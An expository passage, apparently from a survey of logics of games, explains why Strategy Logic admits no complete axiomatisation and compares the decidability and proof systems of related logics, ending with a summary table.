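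Strategy Logic has no complete axiomatisation, because its formulas can encode arithmetic. For each statement of arithmetic, such as that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, there is one formula that is satisfiable exactly if the statement is true and another that is satisfiable exactly if it is false. One of the two is unsatisfiable, so its negation is valid. If a machine could list the valid formulas of Strategy Logic, this negation would eventually appear, and we would know whether the statement is true. The machine would therefore let us decide every statement of arithmetic, which is impossible by the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing.

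Conversely, satisfiability in Strategy Logic can be translated into second-order arithmetic. The games have at most countably many states and actions, so sets of numbers can encode the games and their strategies. Satisfiability in Strategy Logic is therefore exactly as hard as truth in second-order arithmetic.

Pshenitsyn's formulas and the formula for Nash equilibrium both belong to the Boolean-goal fragment. Catta and colleagues mention a similar conjecture about a weaker language, basic strategy logic, in which each player has their own strategy variable. Pshenitsyn's construction doesn't directly settle that conjecture, because it assigns the same variable to different players.

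### Why infinitely many premises do not help

For mixed strategies, Sack and van der Hoek proved a strong completeness theorem using rules with infinitely many premises. A well-known example of such a rule in arithmetic is the ω-rule, which derives "φ is true of every number" from the premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. If we add the ω-rule to the usual axioms, every true sentence of arithmetic that does not mention sets becomes provable.

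Pshenitsyn shows that such rules cannot make a proof system for Strategy Logic complete if a machine can compute the nth premise from the conclusion and n. In a system with these rules, a formula is provable exactly if it belongs to every set of formulas that contains the axioms and is closed under the rules. This definition has a single quantifier over sets, so if the system were complete, validity in Strategy Logic would have a definition of the same form. But Pshenitsyn's translation reduces the truth of every sentence of second-order arithmetic to validity in Strategy Logic, and no definition of that form can capture the truth of all these sentences, because they can contain any number of alternating quantifiers over sets.

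### Actions and strategies

First-Order Coalition Logic has a complete axiomatisation, but Strategy Logic has none, even if "next" is its only temporal operator. The results differ because a variable in First-Order Coalition Logic stands for a single action, while a variable in Strategy Logic stands for a strategy, which can prescribe a different action after every history.

A strategy can represent the set of even numbers because it combines b's choices at all states into one object, which the formula can refer to again later. Actions alone don't give us such an object. If we choose b's action y before the first round, y is the same at every state, so it gives the same answer for every number. If we choose y after the first round, it can depend on the number, but then we make a separate choice at each state, and no single choice represents the whole set.

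Formulas of First-Order Coalition Logic can be translated into first-order logic by treating states and actions as objects and using a function that gives the next state. Gödel proved that first-order logic has a complete proof system, so this translation is enough to show that an algorithm can list the valid formulas of First-Order Coalition Logic. The translation does not extend to quantifying over strategies, because strategies are functions and first-order logic cannot quantify over all functions.

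If a Strategy Logic formula concerns only the next round, only the first action of each strategy matters, and First-Order Coalition Logic can express the same thing. In XXp, the second "next" refers to a further round, so later actions matter too. The tiling formulas concern only the next round, so no repair to the proof could have used them to show that Strategy Logic has no axiomatisation.

### Restricting the formulas

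Satisfiability for One-goal Strategy Logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL*. Mogavero and colleagues prove that every satisfiable formula of this fragment is true in some game tree with a bounded number of branches at each node, and an automaton can search for such a tree. The formula x < x′ from the tiling proof cannot be written in this fragment, because it compares the results of two strategies of player 1 against the same strategy of player 2. The same restriction excludes the equilibrium formula.

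Another decidable fragment, flat conjunctive-goal Strategy Logic, allows a formula to combine several goals with "and", but does not allow quantifiers over strategies inside temporal operators. Pshenitsyn cites a proof that satisfiability in this fragment is PSPACE-complete. The equilibrium formula is not in this fragment because it connects goals with "if ... then".

One-goal Strategy Logic and the flat conjunctive-goal fragment are decidable, so both have complete axiomatisations, but Catta and colleagues list finding usable ones as future work.

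### Restricting the games

Equilibrium remains expressible if we restrict the games instead of the formulas. In *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts*, Laroussinie and Markey (2013) proved that satisfiability is decidable if players take turns or if there is a fixed limit on the number of actions. They later showed that their method also applies to Strategy Logic.

The method represents strategies as marks on the game tree. When players take turns, a strategy selects one successor at each of the player's positions, so we can mark the selected successors. "There is a strategy" then means "there is a way to place the marks", which can be expressed in an extension of the temporal logic CTL with quantifiers over basic statements. Satisfiability in that extension is decidable. When players move simultaneously, one player's action alone does not select a successor, but if the number of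 actions has a fixed limit, we can label each successor with the actions that lead to it, and the method still works. The method takes non-elementary time in both cases.

Pshenitsyn's construction fails if the number of joint actions is finite or if players take turns. Five players with ten actions each have only 100,000 joint actions, so the states after the first move cannot represent all the numbers. When players take turns, the branches of the game tree never meet again, so there is no grid of simultaneous choices in which to define addition. This is true even though a position can have infinitely many successors and strategies can still represent sets of them. Van Benthem and Klein also observe that grids and trees differ greatly in complexity.

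Restricting players to memory-free strategies, by contrast, makes satisfiability undecidable, even when players take turns and have a fixed number of actions, although it makes model checking easier. A memory-free strategy has to choose the same action whenever play returns to a state, so a formula can express whether two paths lead to the same state. It can therefore describe a grid for the tiling problem by stating that "right, then up" and "up, then right" lead to the same state.

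ATL with strategy contexts, which can express equilibrium, has no complete axiomatisation for finite games if their size has no fixed limit. Laroussinie and Markey report that satisfiability in finite games is undecidable for this logic. Model checking is decidable, so a machine can go through all finite games and list the formulas that are true in at least one. If another machine could list the formulas that are true in all finite games, as a complete axiomatisation would allow, the two lists together would decide satisfiability.

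### Payoff tables with three or more players

In the modal logic of payoff tables with three players, each cell is a triple (x, y, z) of choices, and a basic statement p corresponds to a relation P between three objects. The formula [switch₁]p then becomes

∀xP(x, y, z).

*Modal Logics of Topological Relations* uses this translation into first-order logic for the same modal logic, known as S5³. A machine can therefore list the valid formulas, and a complete axiomatisation exists. If we add a relation between triples for "better for player i", the translation extends to preferences and so covers the equilibrium formula [switchᵢ ∩ >ᵢ]⊥.

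For two players, the S5 laws for each modality and the grid law completely axiomatise the logic without preferences, and the logic is decidable. With three or more players it is undecidable, which *Algebraisable versions of predicate topological logic* (2014) relates to the undecidability of first-order logic with three variables. *Atom-canonicity in algebraic logic in connection to omitting types in modal fragments* (2016) states that no finite set of axioms is enough in this case, so any complete axiomatisation must include infinitely many laws about how the players' choices combine.

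ATL with strategy contexts has the same problem. Once every player has a strategy, ⟨·1·⟩Xp can replace ⟨switch₁⟩p. Laroussinie and Markey describe a reduction of this kind by Nicolas Troquard and Dirk Walther, which shows that satisfiability is undecidable even for formulas about a single round.

### Expressive power and proof systems compared

The table lists what the main logics can express and what kind of proof system each has. "Exists in principle" means that the logic is decidable, so a complete axiomatisation exists.

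| Logic | What it can express | Proof system |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition Logic** | forcing in one round | complete; decidable |
| **ATL** | forcing over many rounds | complete; decidable |
| **ATL\*** | forcing any combination of temporal goals | exists in principle |
| **Game Logic** | forcing in games built from smaller ones | an extension of Parikh's system is complete; decidable |
| **Payoff tables without preferences, two players** | forcing, and changes by one player | complete; decidable |
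| **Payoff tables without preferences, three or more players** | forcing, and changes by one player | complete only with infinitely many axioms; undecidable |
| **First-Order Coalition Logic** | pure equilibrium in one round | complete; undecidable |
| **Strategy Logic, one goal** | replies to strategies, but no comparison of profiles | exists in principle |
| **Strategy Logic, if players take turns or the number of actions is limited** | pure and subgame-perfect equilibrium | exists in principle |
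| **Strategy Logic, Boolean goals** | pure equilibrium over many rounds | impossible, even with ω-rules |
| **Full Strategy Logic** | pure and subgame-perfect equilibrium | impossible, even with ω-rules |
| **First-order theory of the real numbers** | mixed equilibrium in games of a fixed size | complete; decidable |
| **Godo and Marchioni's logic of expectations** | mixed equilibrium in a given game | complete for finite sets of premises |
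| **Sack and van der Hoek's logic of mixed strategies** | mixed equilibrium | complete with infinitary rules |
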